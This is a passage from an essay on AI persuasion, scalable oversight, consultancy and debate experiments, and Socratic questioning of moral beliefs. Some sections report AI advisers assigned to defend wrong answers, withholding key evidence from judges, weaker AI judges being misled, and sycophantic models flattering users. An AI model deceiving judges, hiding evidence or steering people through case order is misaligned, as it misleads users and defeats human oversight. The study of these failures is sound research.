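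*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) describes follow-up work on why the dialogues succeeded. They worked when the AI answered the person's own arguments with factual evidence and alternative explanations. When researchers told the AI to persuade without counterevidence, the effect disappeared, so friendliness and the novelty of talking to a machine cannot explain the change by themselves.

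Hackenburg and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that chatbots have also persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, and someone new to the subject may not be able to tell these chatbots from ones that argue against such beliefs.

Rani and colleagues tested whether people learn to judge for themselves. Over a month, 67 participants looked at pictures with news headlines, some real and some made by AI, and said which were real. They then discussed their answers for up to nine rounds with a GPT-4o chatbot that could search the web. It argued with people who were wrong and supported people who were right. The researchers had already removed the items that the system misjudged, so its help should have been reliable. Afterward, participants judged new items without help.

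With the chatbot's help, people's accuracy rose by 21 per cent on average, but they did not get measurably better at judging items without it. Their accuracy before talking to the chatbot did not change significantly over the month, and their accuracy on new items after talking to it was 15.3 per cent lower in the fourth week than at the start, particularly for fakes. The study had only 67 participants, and all of them used the chatbot, so some of the decline might come from boredom with the task. But the study gives no evidence that being talked out of particular errors teaches people to find the next one. Socrates similarly distinguished a pupil who has learned from a juror who has been persuaded.

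### What lasts, and what people do about it

Effects on political opinions fade more than the conspiracy result would suggest. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people in their contests between AI and human persuaders, and 2,782 of them rated the policies again. Among these people, five to ten months after the conversations, the effect of talking to an AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human persuader had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. One conversation therefore has little lasting effect, though people who consult a chatbot every week may have many such conversations.

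Changing someone's opinion may also have little to do with getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk for about seven minutes with 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom about real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation about the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

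Telling the model to concentrate on facts worked best for changing opinions and worst for winning signatures. In the second study, this instruction raised signing by 16.2 points, while an instruction that let the model combine every technique raised it by 23.7. Asking people to move from small commitments to larger ones, the method closest to what Adeimantus complained of, raised it by 20.6. Across the groups, the size of the opinion change did not predict how many people signed. The conversations mostly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, while the signatures they won came mostly from people who already did.

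These experiments compared persuasive conversations with neutral ones, so they don't show whether a written appeal would have collected as many names. But they make it risky to assume that a format that produces more agreement also produces more action. Persuasion researchers have mostly measured agreement, and the studies comparing conversation with static text in Britain, America and Israel all relied on what people said they thought or would do.

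### Replying without testing

People in these studies could reply, but replying is different from questioning an adviser to find out whether he is right. The AI usually had a position to defend, and the participants were there to have a conversation and rate their opinions. Their pay did not depend on catching a false claim. In the 2026 contests, the researchers also turned off copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the humans' messages, which made it a little harder for a suspicious participant to look something up.

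Most of the experiments also covered policies on which reasonable people disagree, so they could not measure whether anyone ended up closer to the truth. The size of a change in opinion does not show whether a person was misled. Someone who moves three points towards a new tax after hearing a false statistic has been misled, but someone who moves ten points after hearing sound reasons has not.

The conspiracy experiments show that resistance to persuasion is not necessarily protection, and an experiment on economics shows the same about distrust. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held a mistaken belief about economic policy. Each discussed the belief for three rounds with GPT-4.1, which corrected the mistake. Some first read a short message saying that the model was biased against their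 party.

The warning made people trust the AI less and made them harder to persuade. It also left them more attached to an error, because it cut the effect of the AI's correction by 28 per cent.

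## Do people who question an AI adviser reach the right answer more often?

DiGiuseppe and Robison could tell that their warning about political bias did harm because they knew which beliefs were mistaken. To find out whether questioning an adviser protects people, researchers likewise need problems with a right answer and an adviser who sometimes defends a wrong one.

In the usual arrangement, called consultancy, a judge chooses between two answers and can question one better-informed adviser. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. Researchers tell the adviser which answer to defend, and half the time it is the wrong one. The judge does not know whether the adviser is defending the right answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a similar position.

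The even split makes the results easy to read. Suppose a judge knows nothing about the subject and accepts the adviser's answer a fraction *b* of the time, whether or not it is true. He is right *b* of the time when the adviser is honest and 1 − *b* of the time when it is not, so his overall score is

½*b* + ½(1 − *b*) = ½

A person scores 50 per cent whether he trusts every adviser completely, distrusts every adviser completely or falls somewhere in between. He can do better only by reacting differently to honest and dishonest advisers.

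### Stories the judge has not read

In most of the experiments before 2025, the adviser knows more because he has read a story that the judge has not. The stories, mostly science fiction of about 5,000 words, come from a reading test called QuALITY. Researchers pick questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that people with unlimited time got right. They keep only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The judge sees only the sentences that the adviser quotes, and software marks the quotations that match the text exactly. The adviser can therefore leave out inconvenient passages but cannot pass off an invented one as genuine.

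In the first experiments, the judges could not ask questions. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right or wrong answers to questions about stories, in up to 500 characters and with one to three quotations. Then 194 people chose between the answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story. Some had only the story, some also had the quotations, and some had the story, the quotations and the arguments for both sides. People were most accurate with the story and quotations but no arguments. A quarter of those who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments, but they were no more or less accurate than the rest.

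*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether judges would do better if they could also read each side's written reply to the other. The 16 judges had up to five minutes per decision. Those given the story and quotations chose correctly 74.8 per cent of the time. Those who also read the arguments and counter-arguments did so 72.2 per cent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. When judges had an incentive to abstain unless they were at least 75 per cent sure, both groups were wrong in about 13 per cent of cases.

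One question asked what mainly concerned an alien ship that had captured some travellers. The right answer was delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer who defended the wrong answer quoted the ship's machine, which says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The writer then added that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The quotation is genuine, but the story never mentions bounty hunters. A judge who had only the quotation would want to ask whether the story mentions them.

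### Questioning one adviser

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the stories completely from the judges and let them ask whatever they liked. Nineteen people, most of them experienced competitive debaters at New York University, served as both judges and advisers. In each round the judge wrote to the adviser and gave a probability for each answer, and could stop at any time.

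In 96 sessions with one human adviser, the judges picked the right answer 74 per cent of the time, after four rounds on average. They did much better when the adviser was honest. Dishonest human advisers deceived them in 40 per cent of sessions, even though the judges could ask any question.

In 2023, GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right in 87 per cent of the sessions in which it did so, but in only 74 per cent of those in which it defended the right answer. Michael and colleagues suggest that catching the model in a clumsy lie settled the matter for a judge, while a judge who caught no lie could still doubt the model.

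The researchers ranked the judges by a score that rewarded them for stating their confidence honestly:

score = log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the judge's final probability for the right answer, and *t* is the number of times he chose to continue. Someone who says 50 per cent at the start and asks nothing scores −1. The average judge with a human adviser scored −1.24, so although these judges were right about three times in four, they would have scored better by saying 50 per cent and asking nothing. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for no more than about 0.2 of the loss. Confident mistakes lower the score far more, since a judge who gives the right answer only a 5 per cent chance scores below −4. The judges in these sessions tended to be overconfident.

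In 52 per cent of the sessions where the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge had failed to get a key piece of evidence out of a dishonest adviser. Khan, Hughes and colleagues found the same weakness with a stronger AI adviser in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They had GPT-4-Turbo draft 16 versions of each argument and used the one that a copy of the model rated most persuasive. Their 21 human judges were right 78 per cent of the time with one adviser, compared with 60 per cent for people who saw only the question and the two answers. The judges' mistakes involved evidence they could not extract in 74 per cent of cases, and trust in an adviser who had offered no plausible evidence in only 14 per cent.

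A dishonest adviser would quote only the passages that supported its answer, whatever the judge asked. If the judge saw no contrary passage, they could not know whether the adviser was hiding one or none existed.

AI judges became less accurate as the adviser became more skilled. When Khan and colleagues selected each argument from a larger number of drafts, the selection improved the case for wrong answers more than the case for right ones. Human judges' results differed less between honest and dishonest advisers when the advisers were weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1.

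### Does the asking itself help?

These results do not isolate the effect of the questions. A judge with an adviser gets arguments and quotations as well as replies, and any of these might explain the rise from 60 to 78 per cent. A test that did isolate it would give two groups the same adviser and let only one group ask it questions.

Of these experiments, a comparison by Khan and colleagues came closest to testing whether questioning an AI adviser helps human judges. In the interactive version, judges put their own questions to the adviser over three rounds. In the static version, GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions and judges read the finished transcript. The researchers found no significant difference between the two. But since both versions contained questions, the comparison does not show how the judges would have done without any.

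*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, reports experiments with AI judges on nine tasks, including reading, mathematics and logic. Cutting the exchange from three rounds to one, which left the adviser no later round in which to answer the judge, made no significant difference.

Khan and colleagues did find that AI judges with a single adviser became more accurate as sessions on their stories lengthened, up to six rounds. The judges became less willing to believe any adviser, honest or dishonest, but the drop was larger for dishonest ones. Questioning therefore worked partly by making the judges more suspicious in general, which helps only if the adviser often lies.

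### Adding an opponent

The judge can also hear a second adviser who defends the other answer. In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, judges of 154 debates between people were right 84 per cent of the time, ten points more than with one human adviser. They needed an average of 2.7 rounds instead of four, and their average score rose to −0.89, better than that of a judge who asks nothing. Khan and colleagues found a similar gain in accuracy with AI advisers, from 78 to 88 per cent.

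The opponent has also read the story and can quote what a liar leaves out, so the judge no longer has to guess what to ask for. Judges' mistakes in debates often happened because the honest debater had missed a useful passage. Judges also sometimes decided too soon. In a quarter of the debates between people that they got wrong, they stopped after one round, before either side could reply to the other.

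However, an opponent has to be competent. When GPT-4 played both debaters in 2023, judges were right 78 per cent of the time, no better than the 80 per cent they reached with GPT-4 as a single adviser. GPT-4 quoted too little from the stories and often repeated the same quotations.

Khan and colleagues found that when two debaters argued against each other, human judges showed no measurable difference in accuracy whether they could question the debaters or only read the exchange. AI judges were slightly less accurate when a model asked questions during the debate.

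An opponent gives the judge both a case for the other answer and replies to the first adviser's case. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares AI judges who heard one adviser, two advisers who did not reply to each other, and a full debate. The judges were right 73.5, 82.2 and 82.5 per cent of the time on easier questions, and 56.7, 62.0 and 65.7 per cent on harder ones. Hearing the other side accounted for nearly all the gain on the easier questions, but replies accounted for about two-fifths of the gain on the harder ones. Hippias's proposal to answer one speech with another and let the audience decide would therefore have worked fairly well on the easier questions.

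Debate works particularly well for questions about a story the judge can't see, because one quotation can settle the answer. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every task. But when the AI judges and the advisers had the same information, as in mathematics and logic, judges who heard a debate did only slightly better than judges who answered alone, or no better. On the reading tasks, judges who read the text themselves did best. Someone who can get the adviser's source may do better to read it than to question the adviser about it.

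### Claims people already have opinions about

People often consult an adviser about something they already half believe, unlike judges asked about an unfamiliar story. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. The adviser, GPT-4o, could cite scientific sources. Judges gave an opinion, questioned the adviser over three rounds, and then answered again.

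With one adviser, accuracy hardly moved, from 61.4 per cent before the conversation to 60.0 per cent after it. But this average over 448 sessions combines very different cases:

| Judge's first answer | Answer the adviser defended | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

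Advisers who defended the truth raised the judges' accuracy from 62 to 84 per cent, and those who defended a falsehood lowered it from 61 to 37 per cent. The judges could tell the difference to some extent, since 75 per cent of those who began with the wrong answer gave it up after questioning a truthful adviser, but 51 per cent of those who began with the right answer still gave it up after questioning an untruthful one.

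These figures allow a rough estimate of when it pays to question a single adviser. If the adviser defends the truth a fraction *q* of the time, then

judge's accuracy = 0.84*q* + 0.37(1 − *q*)

On their own, the judges were right about 61 per cent of the time, so questioning the adviser helps once *q* is a little above one half. Someone who accepted every answer would be right *q* of the time, which is better than questioning once *q* passes about 0.7. If an adviser is right nine times in ten, the formula gives 79 per cent for the judge who questions and 90 per cent for the one who accepts everything. Questioning therefore beats both alternatives only when the adviser is rather unreliable, with *q* between those two thresholds.

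The estimate assumes that judges would treat a reliable adviser as they treated this one. In practice they would probably come to trust it more, which would help them when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong. The estimate also assumes that a model's own mistakes are as easy to spot as errors that researchers told it to defend.

Kenton and colleagues tested the second assumption on AI judges, using advisers that defended the answer they would have given themselves. On the reading tasks, the adviser was right 88 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, judges did worse than with an adviser assigned the wrong answer, probably because a model's own mistakes tend to fall on harder questions. Overall, judges on these tasks were more accurate with one such adviser than with a debate. If the first adviser is usually right, its opponent is usually arguing for a falsehood. Debate was much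 better only when the first adviser was wrong.

In the COVID-19 experiment, where a single adviser was wrong about half the time, debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. Most of its advantage was among people with mainstream views, who abandoned a right answer in 23 per cent of sessions after questioning one adviser and in 9 per cent after a debate. Sceptics improved with either arrangement, and the difference between the two could be due to chance.

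After people questioned one adviser, their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a person states and what turns out to be true. Zero is perfect, and always saying 50 per cent gives 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after questioning one adviser, so in the second case they would have done better by always saying 50 per cent. Among people with mainstream views who began and ended with a wrong answer, talking to one adviser raised confidence by 20.0 per cent, about twice as much as a debate did.

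### A stronger adviser

A newer experiment uses a much stronger adviser, Claude Opus 4.5, from the AI company Anthropic. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied 507 people across ten scientific and technological subjects. About half the participants began with a mistaken general idea of their subject. For example, someone might believe that supersonic aircraft had never existed, and then have to say whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research.

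Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change of two people in a group of about 80, but confidence rose. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. This is weaker evidence for debate than it looks, because the debate group started lower and the final gap of about nine points between the groups could easily be due to chance with so few people. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, and no outside experts checked them.

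AI judges could be misled too. Claude Sonnet 4 already knew many of the answers, but its accuracy fell from 84.4 to 76.6 per cent after it questioned a single adviser. Someone who has a second, weaker model question the first as a safeguard might therefore get a worse answer than the second model would have given on its own.

Combining several people's judgements worked better. When Carro and colleagues pooled the votes of people who had heard the same debate, giving more weight to confident ones, the group's accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate before answering again did not improve accuracy. Khan and colleagues found that pooling several human judges raised accuracy after debates from 88 per cent to at least 95. Socrates preferred the vote of the one man he was talking to, but the people in these studies had heard both sides and made up their own minds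 before their votes were pooled.

### Outside the experiments

The judges in these experiments had reason to be wary, because the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that other researchers have criticised this arrangement as a benchmark for comparing methods. Ordinary advisers make sincere mistakes more often than they defend assigned answers, and people who consult them are not usually on guard.

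The conversations were also short, with those about COVID-19 averaging 11 minutes. The judges in the study by Khan and colleagues answered 47 questions over four weeks without learning which answers were right. None of the experiments followed people who had used the same chatbot for months. Such a user might learn where it goes wrong, but might also stop questioning it because it has been right so often.

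None of the experiments tested a person against an adviser with far greater powers of reasoning. The adviser's advantage was usually that it had read a story the judge had not, and the judge could overcome this by seeing the right sentence. Carro and colleagues used harder subjects, but these were difficult because they required specialist facts, not long chains of argument. Michael and colleagues warn that on some questions both debaters might do best with arguments too complicated for the judge to follow. Seeing another quotation would not help the judge in those cases.

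Finally, the judges always chose between two answers, one of which had already been marked as correct. Michael and colleagues admit that their judges were partly guessing what the question's author had in mind. When a man asks whether to move his mother into a care home, no one has marked a correct answer in advance. A good answer depends on his circumstances and on what he and his mother care about, so the adviser has to find these out from him. Michael and colleagues warn that advisers could here persuade a person to accept a framing of the question that leads to an answer against his own interests.

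## Does the check work on moral questions, where there is no answer key?

The man deciding about his mother's care home can test the advice he gets only against what he believes and cares about, because he has no sum to check and no story in which to look up the answer. Socrates had no answer key either when he asked whether doing wrong is worse than suffering it, so he used the answerer's own beliefs as the standard.

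Socrates could do this because he thought people agree about more than they realise. In Plato, he tells Polus that everyone already agrees with him about wrongdoing. In *Gorgias (Excerpts)*, he tells Callicles that people could never explain their impressions to one another if they had no feelings in common (481c). A little later he warns that unless Callicles can refute philosophy's claims, Callicles will be at odds with himself for the rest of his life.

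Polus denied holding the belief Socrates credited him with. Benson (2009), in *Socratic Method*, explains that Socrates counts whatever follows from the things a man knows he believes as one of his beliefs, even if he has never noticed the connection. But Socrates does not deny that Polus also believes the opposite. Once Polus sees the conflict, he needs a reason to give up one belief and keep the other.

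### Which belief should go?

In 1983 Vlastos, who had earlier doubted the refutation of Polus, named this difficulty "the problem of the elenchus". The survey *Socratic Philosophizing* illustrates it with Charmides, a young man who tells Socrates that sound-mindedness is restraint, then grants that sound-mindedness is always a fine thing and that restraint sometimes is not. These three statements cannot all be true, so he gives up the definition, but he could equally have kept it and decided that restraint is always fine.

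Vlastos thought Socrates claimed to prove his conclusions, because at 479e Socrates asks Polus whether he has not proved that what he said was true. To justify that claim, Vlastos attributed two assumptions to Socrates and drew a conclusion from them.

1. Anyone who has a false moral belief also has true beliefs that entail its denial.
2. Socrates' moral beliefs are consistent with one another.
3. All of Socrates' moral beliefs are therefore true.

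If one of Socrates' beliefs were false, then by the first assumption he would also hold true beliefs that contradict it. By the second assumption, his beliefs don't contradict each other, so they must all be true. On Vlastos' account, Socrates also believes the concessions he asks for, so they must be true, and the answerer's thesis, which they contradict, must be false.

The reasoning is valid, but the first assumption is very strong. A slaveholder may think that slaves are naturally inferior and that inferior people benefit from having masters. If Vlastos' Socrates is right, this man must also believe something true that condemns slavery. Perhaps he does, since he would hate to be a slave himself, but he can reply that he is not inferior. Socrates never argues for the assumption. His only support for it is his experience that people who deny his views end up contradicting themselves.

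Richard Kraut objected in the same volume that no argument can prove all its own premises, so Socrates needed only to find the answerer's concessions more plausible than the thesis. Kraut also doubted that Socrates could expect always to have another argument ready if an answerer took back a concession. He doubted too that Socrates thought his own beliefs wholly consistent, since he often admitted to being perplexed. Vlastos replied that he could find evidence for the first assumption only in the *Gorgias*. He suggested that Plato had supplied it to defend Socrates' method and soon saw that experience could not justify it.

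According to Kraut's reply, Charmides should drop his definition if he is surer of the two concessions together than of the definition. Otherwise, he should re-examine the concessions. This helps him only as far as his confidence is well placed, and the questioner may have changed that confidence during the questioning.

Benson thinks that Socrates' questioning shows that the answerer lacks knowledge, and that Socrates was not trying to prove the thesis false. Socrates requires only that the answerer knowingly believe his concessions. The answerer believes the thesis too, so neither has a better claim to be true. But the two conflict, and anyone who knew what courage or justice was would not contradict himself about it. Benson counts 34 people whom Socrates talks to in the early dialogues. Socrates examines 21 of them on some claim to wisdom. None turns out to be wise, and he convinces only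 seven that they are ignorant.

Brown raises a serious problem for this view in *Socratic Methods*. Plato's *Euthydemus* portrays two brothers who refute people for sport, and if Socrates' refutations do not pursue the truth, it is hard to say how he differs from them. Benson answers that the brothers are content with contradictions in words, while Socrates looks for contradictions in what people believe. Brown still finds it awkward that Socrates sometimes says he is seeking the truth.

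Brown discusses other scholars who think that Socrates becomes confident over many conversations. If everyone who defends injustice ends in contradiction, that is some evidence against injustice, even though no single refutation proves much. But Socrates asked the questions in all those conversations, so his record shows only that his opponents contradict themselves when he questions them. To find out whether his own side would do better, we would need someone equally skilled to question people who agree with him.

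Davidson points out in *Plato's Philosopher* that removing the contradictions from our beliefs may reduce our knowledge as easily as increase it, because we do not know which beliefs are false. Polus could have become consistent by deciding that doing wrong is not shameful, which is roughly what Callicles thought.

### Order changes the answer, even for philosophers

If the answerer's beliefs are the standard, they need to stay the same while he answers. Philosophers often test moral principles on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the version called Switch, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, he can stop it only by pushing a man into its path. Many people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the man. The usual justification is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse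 to harm someone as a means to a good result than as a foreseen side effect.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave such cases to professional philosophers and two comparison groups in different orders. The order affected all the groups' judgements to a similar extent. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Schwitzgebel's (2012) blog post on the study, reports that 62 per cent of the philosophers who saw Switch first later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, against 46 per cent of those who saw Push first. When the order of a second pair of cases worked in the same direction, the figures were 70 and 28 per cent. Every philosopher had seen all the cases before being asked about the doctrine.

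Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to make the effect go away in a larger study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), with 497 participants who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics. Of those who saw Switch and Push, 24 per cent rated the two acts as equally good or bad when Switch came first, and 45 per cent when Push did. In place of Push, some participants saw a case in which the bystander pulls a lever to drop a man into the vehicle's path. Across both versions, the share of ethics specialists who rated their two cases alike was 26 or 56 per cent, depending on the order. The specialists were clearly no better than other philosophers at resisting the effect, though not reliably worse.

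Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order affected them just as much.

The evidence that order changes the principles people endorse afterwards is much weaker than the evidence that it changes their judgements about particular cases. In the 2015 study, 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed double effect after seeing Switch first and 62 per cent after seeing it second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 66 philosophers went through conditions close to the original ones, too few to show whether the first result was a fluke.

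Order mainly affected ratings of Switch. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), people rated Switch 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, while the rating of Push changed by only 0.3. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that order affects only acts people normally accept, and only when an act they reject comes immediately before. The small change for Push suggests that this is slightly too strict, but it is a good first approximation.

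Aristotle said that an extreme alternative makes a moderate one look better, but here the moderate act looked worse, perhaps because people wanted to be consistent with what they had just said. A questioner who wants someone to condemn an act could therefore first ask about a similar but worse one. Socrates relied on people's desire for consistency to expose bad beliefs, but the same desire may make them extend a judgement too far.

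Wording mattered even more than order. In one case from the same study, a disease threatened 800 people. Participants could save 200 for certain or take a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Across cases of this kind, 32 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were worded as the number of people who would be saved, and 79 per cent when the same outcomes were worded as the number who would die.

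Some philosophers reply that findings about ordinary people do not discredit trained judgement, an argument known as the expertise defence. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* suggests that this defence may only have delayed the challenge, since researchers could run the same tests on experts. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later tested expert ethicists for five biases and found them subject to some, although they did slightly better than laypeople in some respects. A better reason for caution about these findings is that the experiments use strange cases and take minutes, and people may be steadier about duties they have lived with for years.

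### Two honest routes to opposite principles

Order could matter in a real decision. Suppose the mother of the man with the care-home question is ninety and has a few weeks to live. A scan has found an untreatable cancer. She asks her son whether the scan was clear. He asks an adviser what to tell her, and the adviser replies with questions.

1. A doctor finds that a patient is seriously ill and tells him he is well, so that he will enjoy his holiday. Was that wrong?
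2. Was it wrong because the patient had a right to the truth about his own body, even if he would have been happier without it?
3. Is your mother's scan about her own body in the same way?

The son says yes each time. He concludes that people have a right to the truth about their health, however much it hurts, and that he should tell her. Now suppose the adviser had asked different questions.

1. A woman with severe dementia asks every morning where her husband is. He died years ago, and each time she hears this she grieves as if for the first time. May her nurse say that he is out?
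2. Is that acceptable because the truth would only hurt her, and she could do nothing with it?
3. Would the truth about the scan hurt your mother, and could she do nothing with it?

He says yes again. He concludes that a kind lie is acceptable when the truth can only hurt, and that he may tell her the scan was clear.

Neither adviser has lied, hidden a step or changed the meaning of a word. Each began with a case that has an easy answer, asked the son for his reason, and applied it to his mother. The reason seems sufficient because the son has not yet considered the case that would make him qualify it. An adviser who sincerely believed in honesty might well choose the first sequence, and one who had watched a parent die in distress might choose the second.

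Putting both sequences to him would expose the conflict, as Socrates would want, but would not tell him which principle to give up. He might find a third belief that helps, for instance that his mother can still say goodbye to people if she knows, while the woman with dementia cannot. This would fit Vlastos' first assumption, that true beliefs are there to be found, but somebody would have to think of asking about goodbyes for him to find this one.

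### An assistant that questions and does not instruct

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020), the philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed an AI system that would take the role of Socrates and help users reason better by questioning them. It would bring relevant facts to their attention, ask what they mean by their concepts, test their logic and remind them of their limitations, but leave the decision to them. Lara and Deckers rejected designs in which a machine would make moral decisions for people, and also designs in which users would enter their values and receive advice based on those values.

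This proposal has advantages over a machine that gives verdicts. The user practises giving reasons and can object when a question misses the point. The experiment on flawed statements by Danry and colleagues gives the proposal some support, because questions helped people more than explanations did. But those statements contained errors of logic that a question could expose. The two sequences of questions about the mother contain no such errors, and an assistant could ask either while fully following Lara and Deckers' proposal. Its moral influence would come from which cases it raised first.

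Richard Volkman and Katleen Gabriels, in *AI Moral Enhancement* (2023), preferred several artificial advisers trained in different traditions of wisdom to a single Socrates. With such a panel, the son might encounter both sequences and see that each came from a particular tradition. He would then have to judge between the advisers himself, with no more expertise than before.

Questioning may also make people better at defending what they already think. Schwitzgebel takes the 2012 results to mean that part of philosophers' skill is choosing principles to justify judgements that the order of the cases had influenced. An assistant that helps a user state his reasons clearly might teach him the same skill. Klosko's conditions for successful questioning also apply, since a user who does not want to change can answer as Callicles did or end the conversation.

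Researchers have tested AI systems that give moral advice or approval more than systems that question people about their principles. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed real conflicts from their own lives, flattering replies made people surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also rated the flattering replies as better and trusted the model more. Advice that starts from the user's beliefs can easily leave them unchallenged, whereas Socrates challenged the beliefs of the people he questioned.

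People's ratings are a poor guide to the quality of moral advice. Dillion and colleagues (2025), in *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*, found that Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. This shows that people will readily listen to such a system, but there was no independent measure of whose advice was right.

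A model's moral advice can also depend on how the question is worded. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) report in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* that most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas. A user could therefore get opposite advice by asking whether to do something or whether to refrain from it. The models also favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did.

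In an older experiment, *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl had 767 Americans read a statement by ChatGPT for or against sacrificing one life to save five, then judge a dilemma of that kind. Their judgements tended to follow the statement, even when they knew that a chatbot had written it. Yet 80 per cent said that it had not influenced them, so they would have seen no reason to guard against its influence.

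### The same questions for millions

Two friends, two priests or two nurses who discuss the scan with the son may start from different cases. Across a whole society, some of these differences cancel out. This protection is lost when many people consult a single AI adviser that tends to start from the same case.

If a million people considered Push and Switch and all met Switch first, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results suggest that about 240,000 would rate the two acts alike. If all met Push first, about 450,000 would, and if half met each case first, about 345,000 would. Choosing which case comes first could therefore change the answers of some 210,000 people, without a false statement or any intention to persuade. These figures assume that users behave like the academics in the study, so they show only how a modest effect adds up.

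A shared sequence of questions also weakens two ways people check their opinions. Pooling judgements helped in the debate experiments because different people made different mistakes, but people who have answered the same questions in the same order are more likely to share a mistake. The son may also take the agreement of everyone he knows as confirmation, even though they have all consulted the same adviser.

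With so many users, however, a developer could ask the questions in random order and measure whether the order changes people's conclusions, which a teacher with a handful of pupils could not do. Outsiders could also study a standard sequence of questions and publish the ones it leaves out. The developer would have to want to run the first test, and would have to give outsiders access for the second.

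### Defences for someone who expects to lose the argument

The easiest defence is to pause, as Chrysippus advised doing before the unclear cases, because it takes no skill in argument. A short pause seems to do little, since 15 seconds did not help the philosophers. A night or a week may do more, since the opinions people took from AI conversations had mostly faded some months later, but the effect of good arguments fades too. The son cannot wait long, because his mother has asked him today.

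He could ask for the whole argument in writing, then compare the first step with the last, look for a word that changes its meaning, and show the text to his sister. But he would give up the chance to interrupt, and the adviser would still decide the order and what to leave out. The first sequence would look perfectly sound in writing.

Reversing the order deals with that problem more directly. The son could begin with his mother's case, before he has drawn a reason from any other, and then ask the adviser for the cases in the opposite order. But his answers the first time could influence his answers the second time. When philosophers chose twice between a sure rescue and a gamble, described once in terms of lives saved and once in terms of deaths, their second answers moved towards their first, whichever description came first. The son would get a cleaner comparison if a friend went through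 the cases in the opposite order. If they disagree, he learns that he should be less sure, which is useful but may leave him unable to decide.

Asking for the opposite case has the same drawback, only worse. Judges who heard an able opponent usually did better than those who questioned one adviser, and a chatbot will argue the opposing side immediately. But it will also write a fluent defence of a practice that can't be justified. Someone who hears equally polished cases for and against keeping promises may conclude that the question is evenly balanced, which was the effect Arcesilaus wanted.

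Withdrawing a concession is easier with a machine than it was at Callias' house, because no audience is watching. The son can go back to the case of the doctor and the holiday and give a better answer than his first, that the patient had a right to know because he could still seek treatment. But someone who withdraws every inconvenient concession can never learn that he is wrong. He can reduce this problem by saying each time what he now thinks about the case that led him to make the concession. If he can only say that he dislikes where the concession leads, he should at least admit that he has a conflict he hasn't explained.

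The last defence is to refuse to be persuaded by arguments one cannot judge. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends this in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. As a young man he read eccentric books of ancient history, such as Immanuel Velikovsky's, and found them convincing. He then found the rebuttals convincing too, and went on to read the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that, in this field, finding an argument convincing gave him no evidence that it was true, and that most people are right to ignore clever arguments for strange conclusions.

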